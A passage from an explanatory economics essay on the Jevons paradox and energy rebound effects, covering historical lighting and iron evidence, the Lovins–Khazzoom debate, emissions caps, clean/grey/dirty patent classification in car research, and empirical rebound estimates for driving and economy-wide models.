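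The best long-run evidence on new markets comes from lighting. *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2012) collects British prices and quantities for candles, gas, kerosene and electricity over three centuries. It estimates that the price elasticity of demand for light, in absolute value, rose to 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and fell rapidly in the twentieth century. The price of light here is the cost of the fuel needed to produce it, excluding lamps, so 1.7 corresponds to n × s in the condition above. At the peak, a 1% gain in lamp efficiency would have raised fuel use by about 0.7%.

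This makes sense for people who had spent their evenings in near-darkness. Once a house has a lamp in every room, cheaper light won't lead its owner to use much more of it. Poor countries today may resemble nineteenth-century Britain. Fouquet and Pearson cite an estimate that the lighting rebound in poor rural Indian households was between 50% and 200% in the 1990s. *Approaching Backfire*, a Breakthrough Institute paper sympathetic to Jevons, concedes that backfire may not be the norm in rich countries, where demand for energy can level off.

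### Cause or coincidence

Efficiency and fuel use rose together in Jevons's Britain, but so did population, income and trade. *Bouncebackability*, from the British energy and climate think tank ECIU, suggests that people who infer backfire from this kind of history may be mistaking correlation for causation. Jevons himself named other reasons for coal use to grow. Britain had adopted free trade and repealed laws that held back industry, and a treaty with France guaranteed free exports of coal.

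His Scottish figures allow a rough test of whether efficiency alone could have caused the increase in coal use. If coal per ton of iron fell to a third while total coal use rose tenfold, iron output must have risen thirtyfold. Suppose coal was half the cost of iron, which is only a guess. The saving would then have lowered the price by a third, and the elasticity of demand would have to be above 8 for that to raise sales thirtyfold. Even if coal had been the whole cost, the elasticity would have to be about 3, so efficiency almost certainly didn't cause the whole increase.

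The efficiency gain may still have caused some of the rise in coal use. Iron output only had to more than triple for coal use to rise, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 2.7 if coal was half the cost of iron. That is high but not absurd for a single region, because Scottish ironmasters could take customers from competitors elsewhere. But those competitors would then have burnt less coal, so backfire in Scotland doesn't imply backfire worldwide.

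A deeper problem is deciding what counts as an efficiency gain. Steam engines spread partly because of the crank and the governor, which made their power easier to use but didn't save coal. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos describe a similar problem with the Bessemer process for making steel. The process sharply reduced the fuel needed per ton, and the historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that it ultimately increased the demand for fuel. But Bessemer steel also had many more uses than the wrought iron it replaced, so an unknown share of the extra demand came from the steel's quality.

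Defenders of Jevons can answer that the separation is artificial. A steam engine with an excellent governor would have sold badly if it used as much coal as Savery's pump. There is some direct evidence for this from the engineer James Brindley, who inspected one of Newcomen's engines at the time. He judged that it couldn't spread widely unless it used less coal, because horses, wind and other sources of power were cheaper. This supports Jevons better than the national totals do, since it shows fuel consumption limiting the use of a particular machine. But it concerns an engine that was barely affordable, and it is weak evidence about the effect of improving one that everybody already owns.

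A historian may reasonably count everything that followed from the better engine. A government deciding whether to fund a more efficient boiler has a narrower question: how much fuel would people burn with and without it? Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, calls the paradox extremely difficult to test empirically. His earlier review with Dimitropoulos found no adequate evidence that all cost-effective efficiency gains backfire, but concluded that economy-wide rebounds are probably larger than analysts usually assume.

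*A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) points out that efficiency has been improving for at least three centuries while resource use has grown enormously. British coal output, however, peaked in 1913 and is now below its 1700 level. Jevons had seen no prospect of a substitute as powerful as coal, but oil, gas, nuclear power and wind replaced it in most uses. Neither the earlier rise in coal output nor the later decline settles whether he was right that efficiency increases fuel use. Coal plants kept improving during much of the decline, and without those improvements the substitutes might have replaced them sooner.

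## The case that partial improvements are worth having

In the 1980s the American energy analyst Amory Lovins toured the world with a small suitcase of efficient light bulbs, motors and showerheads. Meadows (1988) reports his claim that the suitcase held the equivalent of 200 large power plants, plus all the oil in the trans-Alaska pipeline. Lovins argued that people want energy only for what it provides, such as hot showers and cold beer, so they are better off if each shower needs less of it. Jevons could have agreed with all of this, but he and Lovins differ over how much more of these things people will use when each takes less energy.

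### Lovins's dispute with Khazzoom

In November 1986 Lovins told a conference of energy economists how much energy he thought more efficient appliances would save. Khazzoom (1987), in *Energy Saving Resulting from the Adoption of More Efficient Appliances*, asked whether the estimates were realistic and how they fitted with the price elasticity Lovins had used. The second question was harder to answer because, in Khazzoom's theory, the rebound equals the elasticity of energy demand. An analyst who assumes people respond strongly to energy prices therefore can't also assume they will ignore a fall in running costs.

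Lovins (1988), in *Energy Saving from the Adoption of More Efficient Appliances*, replied that Khazzoom was wrong "in at least a dozen distinct respects" and denied having ignored rebound. Khazzoom (1989), in *Energy Savings from More Efficient Appliances*, found "precious little substance" in the reply. He complained that much of it was quoted from an environmental group's unpublished work, and he accused Lovins of not understanding basic economics.

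Ruderman, at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, gave a clearer economic answer to Khazzoom in 1988. Suppose electricity prices rise by 10%. Households that keep their old appliances use 2% less electricity, a short-run elasticity of 0.2. After some years, when many of them have bought more efficient appliances, they use 6% less, a long-run elasticity of 0.6. An analyst who puts the long-run figure into Khazzoom's equation will predict a 60% rebound from an efficiency standard. But most of that figure comes from the switch to more efficient appliances, so the better prediction is about 20%.

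Ruderman adds that habits may outlast the prices that caused them. People who learned to turn the heating down at night when energy prices were rising may keep doing so after they buy a better boiler. If so, studies from periods of rising prices would overstate the rebound.

The short-run figure errs in the opposite direction, because it leaves out households that buy a second fridge or cool another room when running costs fall, which was part of Khazzoom's worry. The right number probably lies between the two, and closer to the short-run one if efficient appliances cost more to buy.

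Lovins restated his case in a letter to *The New Yorker* (2011). He wrote that most devices cost little to run and that nobody can find one appliance's savings in an electricity bill. People do spend the money they save, but he estimated that each dollar spent uses only six to nine cents' worth of energy. National Geographic's *Rebounds and Jevons* reaches a similar answer. If a household spends 12% of its income on energy and everything it owns becomes 10% more efficient, it saves 1.2% of its income. If it divides this money between energy and other things as before, the rebound is about 11%. The true figure will be higher, because making the other things takes energy too.

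Lovins also accused his opponents of confusing rebound with the effects of rising wealth. He argued that people buy air conditioners mainly because they have become richer, and that they would have become richer without efficient air conditioners. Koomey makes the same distinction in *More on the rebound effect*, and sees no convincing evidence that efficiency by itself has led people to buy bigger homes and more appliances.

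This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers backfire from a century of rising energy use, but Lovins's own national figures have a similar weakness. He points out that American oil use fell by 17% between 1977 and 1985 while the economy grew by 27%. Oil was also very expensive for much of that time, which gave people a reason to use less as well as to use it more efficiently.

### Demand that levels off

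Once people have about as much of a service as they want, making it cheaper hardly changes how much they use. Economists call this saturation. Lovins wrote that you won't heat your house to sauna temperatures or rewash clean clothes, however efficient the house becomes.

Suppose a family can afford to heat only two of its four rooms, at 1,000 kilowatt-hours each per winter. A new boiler halves the energy needed per room, and the family now heats all four. It still uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours, so the rebound is 100%, but the whole house is warm. Years later, another boiler halves the energy per room again. There are no cold rooms left to heat, so energy use falls to 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That is the full saving an engineer would have predicted, so the rebound is zero.

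Demand for refrigeration levels off even sooner, because a fridge runs all day whatever it costs to run. When running costs fall, its owner can use more refrigeration only by buying a larger fridge or a second one. Saturation therefore limits the hours people use a machine more reliably than it limits the machine's size or power, as the growth in American cars' horsepower showed.

The argument from saturation also applies to only one service at a time. It is strong for heating a house in Denmark but much weaker for cooling one in India. According to Evans (2026), in Carbon Brief's summary of the latest *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), cooling was due to overtake heating in 2026. The agency expects cooling to account for 40% of the growth over the next decade in useful energy, meaning the heat, cold, light and motion that people get from their machines. Much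 of that growth will come from people buying their first air conditioner.

### Partial rebound as a benefit

Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, make the most careful case for efficiency. They distinguish a "zero-cost breakthrough", which makes a product more efficient and changes nothing else, from an improvement brought about by policy. Most studies estimate the rebound from a zero-cost breakthrough, but governments need to know the rebound from a policy. A standard that makes appliances more expensive leaves people with less money to spend, which reduces the rebound and can even make it negative. But a policy may also give people better appliances, which they may use more. When a Mexican programme helped households replace old air conditioners, their electricity use rose, perhaps because the new machines were quieter or otherwise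 nicer to use.

The part of the economy-wide rebound that comes from falling fuel prices can never cause backfire by itself. If Americans need less oil, the world price falls. Buyers elsewhere then use more, but producers pump less, so the world must use less oil than before. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, this price effect offsets about 30% of the saving.

Gillingham and colleagues are less convincing about economic growth. They expect growth to add little to the rebound because energy complements equipment and labour more than it replaces them, and they cite a model that sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.8. An elasticity of 0.8 rules out backfire in the growth model that Saunders used, with energy at 5% of the value of output, but it still gives a rebound of about 84%. Rejecting backfire on these grounds therefore does not show that the rebound is small.

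They judge that the total rebound will not exceed 60% in most cases, though they call this judgement subjective. At least 40% of the expected saving would then remain.

Gillingham and colleagues also object to counting the rebound as a loss. People use more of a service when it gets cheaper because they value it, and Ruderman had already called the rebound a measure of the benefit to consumers. Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound is a benefit of efficiency policy unless it severely harms people other than the user, and that policies designed to suppress it are probably counterproductive.

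The driver from the first section illustrates the limits of this argument. If petrol costs $2 a litre, her new engine cuts the fuel cost of a kilometre from 16 cents to 12.8 cents. Each of her 500 extra kilometres must be worth between those two amounts to her, since she drives them now and didn't before. At an average of 14.4 cents, they are worth $72 to her and cost $64 in petrol, so she gains about $8. Driving them also releases about 74 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If a tonne does more than about $110 of harm, and no petrol tax covers it, the harm from the extra kilometres exceeds her gain from them.

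So even moderate external costs can turn this rebound into a loss. The engine is still well worth having, because on her original 10,000 kilometres she saves $320 and emits about 370 kilograms less. Rebound looks much better where people had been going without. For the family with two cold rooms, the extra heating was probably the biggest benefit of the first boiler.

### Emissions caps and intensity standards

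Whether people's extra use harms the climate depends on the policy in force. Suppose a country has a million cars like the driver's old one. Each emits 184 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and together they emit 1.84 million tonnes a year.

An intensity standard limits emissions per unit of service, so a standard for cars doesn't limit how far people drive. If the government requires 147 grams per kilometre and people drive the same distance, emissions fall to 1.47 million tonnes. If they drive 5% more, emissions are 1.55 million tonnes, the same 20% rebound as before. If they drove 30% more, emissions would rise to 1.91 million tonnes, and every car would still comply.

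A cap limits total emissions. Suppose petrol sellers need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide their fuel will release, and the government issues 1.4 million permits a year. With the old engines, the price of petrol has to rise until the average car covers only about 7,600 kilometres a year. With the new engines, the same permits are enough for about 9,500. People drive further, but emissions are still 1.4 million tonnes, so the argument that rebound is a benefit needs no exception for carbon dioxide under a cap.

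But the cap also removes the emissions saving from the better engine. The engine makes the cap cheaper to comply with, which may persuade a government to issue fewer permits next year. If the government never issues fewer permits, subsidizing efficient engines under the cap does not reduce capped emissions.

The cap also has to be binding. If engines improve so much that drivers would emit less than 1.4 million tonnes even without the cap, any extra driving raises emissions. Emissions outside the cap can still rebound, such as when drivers spend their savings on goods from a country without one.

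### Efficiency and capture in climate scenarios

Few countries cap all their emissions, and clean energy is not yet growing fast enough to meet all new demand. According to the Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026), world energy supply grew by about 1% in 2025, and clean electricity met only about 40% of the increase. On these figures, clean electricity could have met all of the increase if efficiency gains had saved a further 0.6% of the world's energy after rebound, limiting supply growth to 0.4%. With a rebound of 40%, those gains would have had to save 1% before rebound.

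Global energy efficiency is improving, but slowly. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Global Energy Efficiency Improves 1.8% in 2025, India Leads at 4%*, reports IEA figures showing improvements of 1.8% in 2025 and about 1% in 2024. At the COP28 climate talks in 2023, governments agreed to aim for about 4% a year by 2030.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, published its latest assessment of ways to cut emissions in 2022. The IPCC estimates that demand-side measures could cut emissions from sectors such as buildings, transport and industry by 40% to 70% by 2050, compared with baseline scenarios. These measures include changes in diet and a switch to electric cars, so efficiency accounts for only part of the reduction.

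In the same assessment's typical scenario that holds warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world uses about 45% less gas in 2050 than in 2019. The use of gas without capture falls by about 70%, so a good part of the remaining gas use depends on capture equipment. Coal use falls by about 95%, and coal use without capture disappears almost entirely.

The IPCC's argument for carbon capture is strongest for cement. Cement makers heat limestone, which releases carbon dioxide from the rock itself, so a kiln that ran on wind power would still emit a great deal. The IPCC expects deep cuts to depend on capture and on replacing part of the cement with other materials until new kinds of cement are ready. In the clean-or-dirty models, a clean substitute already exists and needs only research to catch up. Where no substitute exists yet, there is much less clean technology for capture to hold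 back.

The IEA relies less on carbon capture. In *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage (CCUS)*, an analysis from a think tank critical of the technology, Hauber (2026) puts capture at under 5% of the emission cuts by 2050 in the agency's 2025 net-zero scenario. Renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency provide over 82%. Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little in the 2026 edition. In that edition, the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming. Even the net-zero scenario passes 1.5°C and reaches 1.7°C before temperatures fall.

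### What supporters concede

Lovins wrote in 2011 that people usually offset between zero and a few per cent of the savings by using more energy. Few economists who favour efficiency would now put total rebound that low. *Another Round on Energy Rebound* (2014), by critics of the older view, notes that major reviews had accepted substantially larger effects. Gillingham and colleagues also admit that little is known about whether efficiency gains lead to further inventions, which were the most important source of rebound in the history of the steam engine.

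Badly designed policies can also fail. Besen and Johnson argued that a costly standard must reduce energy use, but they made an exception for a standard that covers only some appliances, because people may switch to less efficient appliances that it doesn't cover.

Carbon capture is still tiny. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026), citing the Global CCS Institute, reports that 113 commercial plants can capture 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around 0.2% of what the world emits from fossil fuels. Some of these plants supply oil fields, which makes their net effect harder to judge. Climate Analytics' *COP31's 'fantasy' CCS target can't blur clean energy reality* estimates that in a year, wind and solar avoided at least 65 times more carbon dioxide than carbon capture did.

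Supporters of efficiency also don't claim that it is enough. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner write in *Reconsidering the Rebound Effect* that LED lamps alone won't solve global warming or poverty but are a step in the right direction for both. This is true of LEDs, which work equally well on solar power, but less clearly true of a more efficient petrol engine, which may delay the switch to electric cars even if the rebound is small.

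## Whether patents can be sorted into clean, grey and dirty

Better petrol engines could delay the electric car by taking up engineers' time as well as by satisfying buyers. Economists count patents to find out what engineers work on, because carmakers rarely publish how they divide their research money between engines and batteries, while every patent carries codes for the technology it protects. Patent offices assign these codes according to what an invention is, but whether it is "clean", "grey" or "dirty" depends on its effect on emissions.

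### The codes behind the classes

Aghion and colleagues took their car patents from a worldwide database run by the European Patent Office. They kept only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, because filing in all three is expensive, so few people do it for a poor idea. That left 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones from 1978 to 2005, held by 3,423 companies and individuals.

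The clean codes cover electric and hybrid drives, regenerative braking and fuel cells. Yamaha's patent on a power supply for an electric vehicle, for example, counts as clean. The dirty codes cover the combustion engine and its parts, such as cylinder heads and starter motors. The grey codes are a subset of the dirty ones and include fuel injection, electrical control of the fuel supply, carburettor devices that stop fuel flowing when the engine idles, and equipment that adds air or other substances to the fuel mixture. The economists chose the grey codes using the European Patent Office's work on climate-related patents and interviews with engineers in the car industry.

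Even with the engineers' help, a code identifies part of an engine, not the inventor's purpose. Precise fuel injection can reduce a car's petrol use or get more power out of the same engine, and inventions for either purpose would count as grey. Some fuel-saving inventions are probably also misclassified as dirty. A piston with less friction saves fuel, but its code puts it among the purely dirty patents.

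The main results count grey patents as dirty. In the 2012 working paper, Aghion and colleagues gave three reasons: the rebound effect, the limits to engine efficiency, and the difficulty of separating grey patents perfectly from purely dirty ones. The rebound argument is the weakest, because the same paper puts the usual estimate for driving at 20% to 25%, which would leave most of the saving intact (though it also cites a study that found 87%). The limit on engine efficiency is a better reason for the long run, since even a very efficient petrol engine burns petrol. The published version no longer lists these reasons in its main text, but it still counts grey patents as dirty. In it, the economists also acknowledge that grey innovation might be enough to cut transport emissions radically, though they think this is unlikely.

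They seem to have been unsure how much engine research was grey. In 2012 they treated the rapid growth in the horsepower of American cars as a sign that grey research was a minority. In 2016 they cited the same figures but wrote that much dirty innovation improved efficiency, and that bigger and more powerful cars had more than offset the gains. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2025), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, applied the same selection of codes to patents from 2000 to 2016 and found that 48% of the dirty patents were grey, so the choice of where to put grey patents affects almost half of the dirty class.

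### Fuel prices and research subsidies

To estimate how fuel prices affect research, Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. They averaged prices, including tax, across countries, giving more weight to large economies and to countries where the firm had taken out many patents before 1986. For the Japanese parts maker Hitachi, the weights were 69% for Japan, 24% for the United States and 3% for Germany. They then tested whether firms whose fuel prices rose faster between 1986 and 2005 changed their patenting more.

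When grey patents are counted as dirty, a 10% higher fuel price is associated with about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. When grey patents are counted separately, the same price increase is associated with roughly 8% more clean patents (an elasticity of 0.85), 3% more grey patents (0.28) and 8% fewer purely dirty ones (−0.83).

The estimate for grey patents falls between those for clean and purely dirty patents, as the economists expected, but it is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from about 5% fewer patents to 11% more, so the true effect could easily be zero, and it could also be as large as the estimate for clean patents. If the errors in the estimates are independent, which they may not be, the gap between grey and clean is well within what chance could produce, but the gap between grey and purely dirty is not. The price data therefore support separating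 grey patents from purely dirty ones more than separating them from clean ones, which is awkward for a baseline that groups grey with dirty.

Splitting the classes also changes the result for government research spending, which has no significant effect on clean or dirty patents in the main results. After the split, 10% more spending is associated with about 0.8% more grey patents, and there is still no significant effect on the others.

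This is only weak evidence against the two-class theory and its assumption that subsidies for clean research work, because the spending figures don't measure clean subsidies. They cover all public research on energy efficiency in transport, which includes diesel engines, fuel additives and public transport as well as electric and hybrid cars, according to the working paper's data appendix. Most of the money went to efficiency. The result mainly shows that public funding for grey research produced grey research, and we can infer little from it about what a large subsidy for electric cars would have done.

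Separating grey patents from purely dirty ones also explains an odd result on path dependence. In the main results, firms with more dirty patents in the past later file more clean patents, though the effect is much smaller than on their later dirty patents. Once the classes are separated, past grey patents are associated with more clean patents, with an elasticity of 0.19, and with fewer purely dirty ones, while past purely dirty patents have no visible link with clean research. Perhaps a firm that has learned to control an engine electronically finds it easier to move on to electric drives. However, the link between grey and clean patents is only weakly significant, and Aghion and colleagues warn that the many overlapping measures of past research make these estimates imprecise.

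### One carmaker's fuel use and everyone's

In the economists' model, higher fuel prices have two opposing effects on grey research. They shrink the market for petrol cars, which makes any research on those cars less profitable. They also make each litre saved worth more to buyers, which makes research on fuel efficiency more profitable. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger, so it is consistent with a small and uncertain elasticity, but also with almost any other result for grey patents.

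The model is also ambiguous about whether a grey invention saves fuel. In the working paper, one carmaker improves its car's efficiency while the average price of competing cars stays the same. With the terms rearranged, the total fuel burnt by that carmaker's customers rises if

σ × s > 1

where σ is the elasticity of demand for that particular car and s is fuel's share of the combined cost of making and fuelling it. This is the backfire condition for Jevons's furnaces, applied to a single model of car.

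This condition is easy to meet. The working paper's typical American car costs $26,850 and burns about $17,000 of petrol over ten years. The lowest estimate of σ that the paper cites is about 5. At that value, fuel is roughly half of the combined cost, and σ × s is about 2.4. If the carmaker improves efficiency by 1%, its customers as a group burn about 1.4% more petrol.

As with Scottish iron, though, much of the increase comes at competitors' expense, because most of the new customers would otherwise have bought another petrol car. If every carmaker made the same improvement, none would take customers from the rest, so the relevant elasticity would be that for petrol cars as a whole. If that were 1, total petrol use would fall by about 0.5%. The condition in the working paper is therefore a poor guide to whether grey research is bad for the climate.

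### Emission standards

Fuel prices are one way to steer carmakers. Many governments also limit the average carbon dioxide emissions per kilometre of the new cars each company sells. Aghion and colleagues found no significant effect of emissions standards on clean patents, but their index measured limits on exhaust pollutants other than carbon dioxide.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh measured how strict carbon dioxide and fuel-economy standards were by how fast the average carmaker has to improve to meet the latest target. In 2009, the European Union announced a limit of 130 grams per kilometre for 2015. New cars then emitted 145.7 grams on average, so carmakers had to cut 2.6 grams a year. The measure is zero if a target is voluntary or the average car already meets it, as was true of American standards before 2010. This may explain why earlier studies, which used only the level of the standard,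 found no effect on green patents.

Stricter standards did lead to more clean patents. The economists attribute to them about 2,000 of the roughly 16,000 clean patents filed between 2001 and 2016. Japanese standards account for about half of the 2,000, and European and American standards for about a quarter each.

Dirty patents did not fall. The estimate is slightly positive and precise enough that more than a very small decline is unlikely. Rozendaal and Vollebergh suggest that regulation was too weak to move research away from engines. Carmakers could have met every standard announced in those years with petrol and diesel cars alone, so better engines also helped them comply.

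The table gives the elasticities for each class. A dagger marks estimates that are significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance would rarely produce them if there were no effect. The clean estimate in the first column is not quite significant at that level.

| Patents | Fuel price with tax (Aghion and colleagues) | Standards (Rozendaal and Vollebergh) | Fuel price before tax (Rozendaal and Vollebergh) |
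|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 0.85 | 0.19† | −0.32 |
| Electric | – | 0.30† | −0.76 |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | – | 0.22† | 0.19 |
| Hybrid | – | 0.13 | −2.21† |
| Grey | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Purely dirty | −0.83† | 0.05 | −1.02† |

Grey patents again look more like clean ones than like purely dirty ones. Standards seem to encourage them a little, and higher fuel prices don't discourage them. The two studies use the same selection of codes, so a mistake in that selection would affect both.

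Gessner (2025), in *Shifting Gears*, provides a useful check with different codes and a different method. He studied carmakers' parts suppliers before and after Volkswagen's diesel scandal of 2015. Diesel cars emitted less carbon dioxide per kilometre than the average petrol car, and many carmakers relied on them to meet European standards. When buyers turned away from diesel, those carmakers were suddenly further from meeting the standards than their competitors, and the demands on their suppliers grew. For each percentage point of extra distance from the target, suppliers filed about 11% more clean patents the following year. Gessner found no detectable change in grey or dirty patents.

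Gessner also found that carmakers under more pressure were more likely to start buying from suppliers with green or grey expertise, which suggests they were still interested in better engines. The difference was larger for grey. A carmaker can fit an existing fuel-saving device without anybody inventing a new one, so patent counts will miss part of the growth in grey technology.

### Where hybrids belong

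All three studies count hybrids as clean, although Rozendaal and Vollebergh write that hybrids could also be grey. Their data support both views. Of the 3,670 hybrid patents, 80% also have codes for electric vehicles, which fits the idea that hybrids are a step towards electric cars, but about 30% also have codes for combustion engines.

More strangely, the table shows hybrid patents falling when fuel gets more expensive, as purely dirty patents do, even though expensive fuel ought to make hybrids more attractive to buyers. Taken literally, the estimate means that a 10% rise in the pre-tax price would cut hybrid patents by about a fifth, which seems much too large. Pre-tax fuel prices move almost in parallel around the world, which leaves little variation for estimating their effect. Rozendaal and Vollebergh suggest that the timing of policy explains the result instead. Japanese and Californian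 rules encouraged hybrids early in the period, and stricter rules elsewhere later favoured electric cars.

Aghion and colleagues classed hybrids as clean and tested that choice in two ways. Dropping hybrids left their main results intact. Moving them to grey lowered the clean elasticity from 0.85 to 0.57, which was no longer significant. The grey elasticity fell by even more, to about zero or slightly below. Clean research still responded more strongly to fuel prices than grey research did, so hybrids don't explain that difference. But with hybrids classed as grey, the evidence that fuel prices encourage clean research at all is much weaker.

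### Climate tags and power stations

Instead of choosing codes by hand, researchers can use the Y02 tags that patent offices provide. A patent can carry these tags alongside its ordinary codes, and they mark technologies that help to limit climate change or adapt to it. The tags are convenient because they cover every industry, but they include improvements to fossil technology. For example, the road transport tags include some for more efficient combustion engines as well as some for electric cars. A researcher who treats every Y02 patent as clean therefore counts much of grey innovation as clean, perhaps unintentionally.

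Rozendaal and Vollebergh think the hand-picked codes match the classes much better than the Y02 tags do. The two approaches are related, though, because Aghion and colleagues drew on the Patent Office's climate classification to choose their grey codes. The tags are probably most useful as a list of candidates for the researcher to divide into clean and grey.

That division matters at least as much for electricity. The Y02 tags have separate groups for renewable energy and for efficient combustion, which includes power plants that combine gas and steam turbines. A study that uses the detailed tags can therefore separate efficient fossil plants from renewables. As Aghion and colleagues point out, the economist David Popp counted grey technology as clean in his 2002 study of American energy patents. He found that a 10% rise in energy prices increased the share of clean power-generation patents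 by only about 0.6%.

An average like this can hide opposite effects. If higher fuel prices raised wind patents by 10% and cut coal boiler patents by 10%, the total for a class with equal numbers of both would not change. We can't tell from the combined figure whether this happened in Popp's data.

A better boiler also shows why the grey class exists. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and a new boiler reduces this to 0.85. The plant now costs less to run, so its owner runs it more often, in place of a gas plant that emits 0.4 kilograms. Emissions rise if the coal plant's output grows by more than about 22%. If the extra output replaces power from an older coal plant instead, emissions fall however much the plant runs, so the same patent can raise or lower emissions.

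### What changes when grey patents move

The estimated effect of prices on "clean" research depends heavily on whether grey patents are counted as clean. The economists Crabb and Johnson included grey technology in their clean class for cars and found an elasticity of about 0.4, less than half the main estimate of Aghion and colleagues. When Aghion and colleagues averaged their own clean and grey estimates for comparison, they got between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the year, so most of the apparent disagreement came from how the two studies classified grey patents.

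Which technology is ahead also depends on how grey patents are classified. Rozendaal and Vollebergh counted 16,627 clean patents and 19,392 dirty ones from 2000 to 2016, with grey patents included in the dirty total. If grey patents are excluded, clean patents lead by about 1.6 to 1. If they are counted as clean, the lead is about 2.5 to 1.

How grey patents are classified affects forecasts. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, Aghion and colleagues found that the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. Prices had to rise by 40% for this to happen by 2020. Both dates would be earlier if grey knowledge were not counted as dirty. The forecasts also look pessimistic in hindsight, since Rozendaal and Vollebergh found that the annual number of new clean patents overtook that of dirty ones in 2009, even with grey patents counted as dirty.

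Other findings hardly depend on how grey patents are classified. Higher fuel prices discourage purely dirty research in both car studies. Standards encourage electric and hydrogen patents, neither of which includes grey technology. They don't reduce engine research, whether or not grey patents are counted as part of it.

How best to classify grey patents depends on the question. If the question is when electric cars could compete without help, counting grey knowledge as dirty makes sense, because a more efficient petrol car is a stronger competitor. If the question is how research will affect emissions over the next decade, that label could be badly wrong, because it puts a fuel-saving injector in the same category as a twelve-cylinder engine. Counting patents can't correct that mistake. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a complete analysis would have to measure how each type of innovation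 affects emissions, and they leave that to future research.

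## How large rebound effects are

Economists know more about the rebound from driving than about any other, because petrol prices change often and odometers record how far cars travel. Most careful estimates for the United States are now below 25%. Estimates for whole economies average more than 50%, and some are close to 100%.

### Driving

Early estimates of the rebound ranged from about 20% to 87%, partly because the effect of fuel costs on driving is easy to misjudge.

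People who expect to drive a lot have good reason to buy an efficient car. Suppose a commuter drives 25,000 kilometres a year in a hybrid, while her neighbour works at home and drives 10,000 in an old van. A survey that compared them would make it look as if efficiency causes people to drive far more, although she had the long commute before she bought the hybrid. Estimates also depend on the period they cover, because when petrol gets more expensive, drivers can skip a few trips straight away but take years to move closer to work.

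Small and Van Dender (2007), in *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel*, estimated driving and fuel efficiency together, using data on American states from 1966 to 2001. They found a rebound effect of 4.5% in the short run and 22% in the long run. The effect shrank as people got richer, and the long-run figure was about 11% at the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001.

In *Heterogeneity in the Response to Gasoline Prices*, Gillingham, Jenn and Azevedo (2015) found that drivers in Pennsylvania drove about 1% less when petrol prices rose by 10%, which implies a rebound of roughly 10%. They used odometer readings from vehicle inspections. These are better than surveys because they don't rely on drivers remembering how far they drove.

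These studies still infer the effect of efficiency from the effect of prices. *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled* (West, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by studying "Cash for Clunkers", a 2009 American programme that paid people to replace inefficient cars. An old car qualified only if it did 18 miles to the gallon or less, so the study could compare otherwise similar owners just above and just below the limit. The owners who qualified bought more efficient cars and did not drive more. But their new cars were also smaller and less powerful, which may have made driving less attractive. The study is therefore good evidence about policies that push people into such cars, but weaker evidence about an engine that saves fuel with no drawbacks.

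Frondel, Peters and Vance (2008), in *Identifying the Rebound*, estimated a larger rebound of 57% to 67% among German households. Germans may respond more because they have better alternatives to driving, or the difference may come from the method. For energy services in general, Berner, Bruns and colleagues (2021), in *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?*, cite an average direct rebound of 10% to 30% in developed countries.

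### Engine progress that went into power

Carmakers can also use better engines to make cars heavier and more powerful, which studies of driving distance don't measure. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimated how much fuel economy carmakers had to give up for extra weight and power, and how this trade-off improved over time. If American cars had kept their 1980 weight, horsepower and torque, their fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% by 2006. By 2004 it had risen by only 6.5%, and the cars were 12% heavier and much more powerful. Many buyers also switched from cars to light trucks, which use more fuel.

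A 60% rise in miles per gallon would have cut the fuel burnt per mile by over a third. The actual rise cut it by about 6%. If the whole difference counted as rebound, the rebound would be above 80%, even without any extra driving.

That would exaggerate the effect of better engines, though. Americans were also getting richer, and petrol was cheap for much of the period, so they would probably have wanted more power anyway. Without the engineers' progress, some would have bought cars that burnt more fuel than the 1980 models. Still, an estimate of 10% or 20% based only on distance driven is probably too low for an engine improvement that carmakers can use as they like.

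### Simulated economies

Economists mostly use computable general equilibrium models to estimate the rebound for a whole country. The models are sets of equations for a country's industries, households and trade, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Researchers run the model with and without an efficiency improvement and compare energy use.

In a typical study, Grant Allan and colleagues (2007) modelled the British economy as 25 sectors, five of which produced energy. They made every industry 5% more energy-efficient and let the economy adjust. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) gives the long-run rebound as 27% for electricity and 31% for other energy. A 5% improvement would therefore cut electricity use by about 3.7%.

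(Santetti summarises the same study as finding 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run. The figures in the review by Brockway and colleagues are more detailed, and they also fit a mechanism that can make the long-run rebound smaller. When people need less energy, energy companies earn less and stop replacing some of their equipment. Supply then shrinks, and prices rise again.)

The results depend heavily on assumptions that seem to have little to do with energy. In one version of the British model, the number of people willing to work was fixed, and the electricity rebound was 21%. When higher wages could draw more people into work, the economy grew more and the rebound was 47%.

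Researchers applied the same 5% improvement to Scotland and got a rebound of 131% for electricity, so electricity use rose by about 1.6%. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, and it sold more when its power became cheaper to produce. Britain as a whole has few such customers abroad. As with Scottish iron in Jevons's time, some of the extra energy use in Scotland presumably replaced energy use elsewhere.

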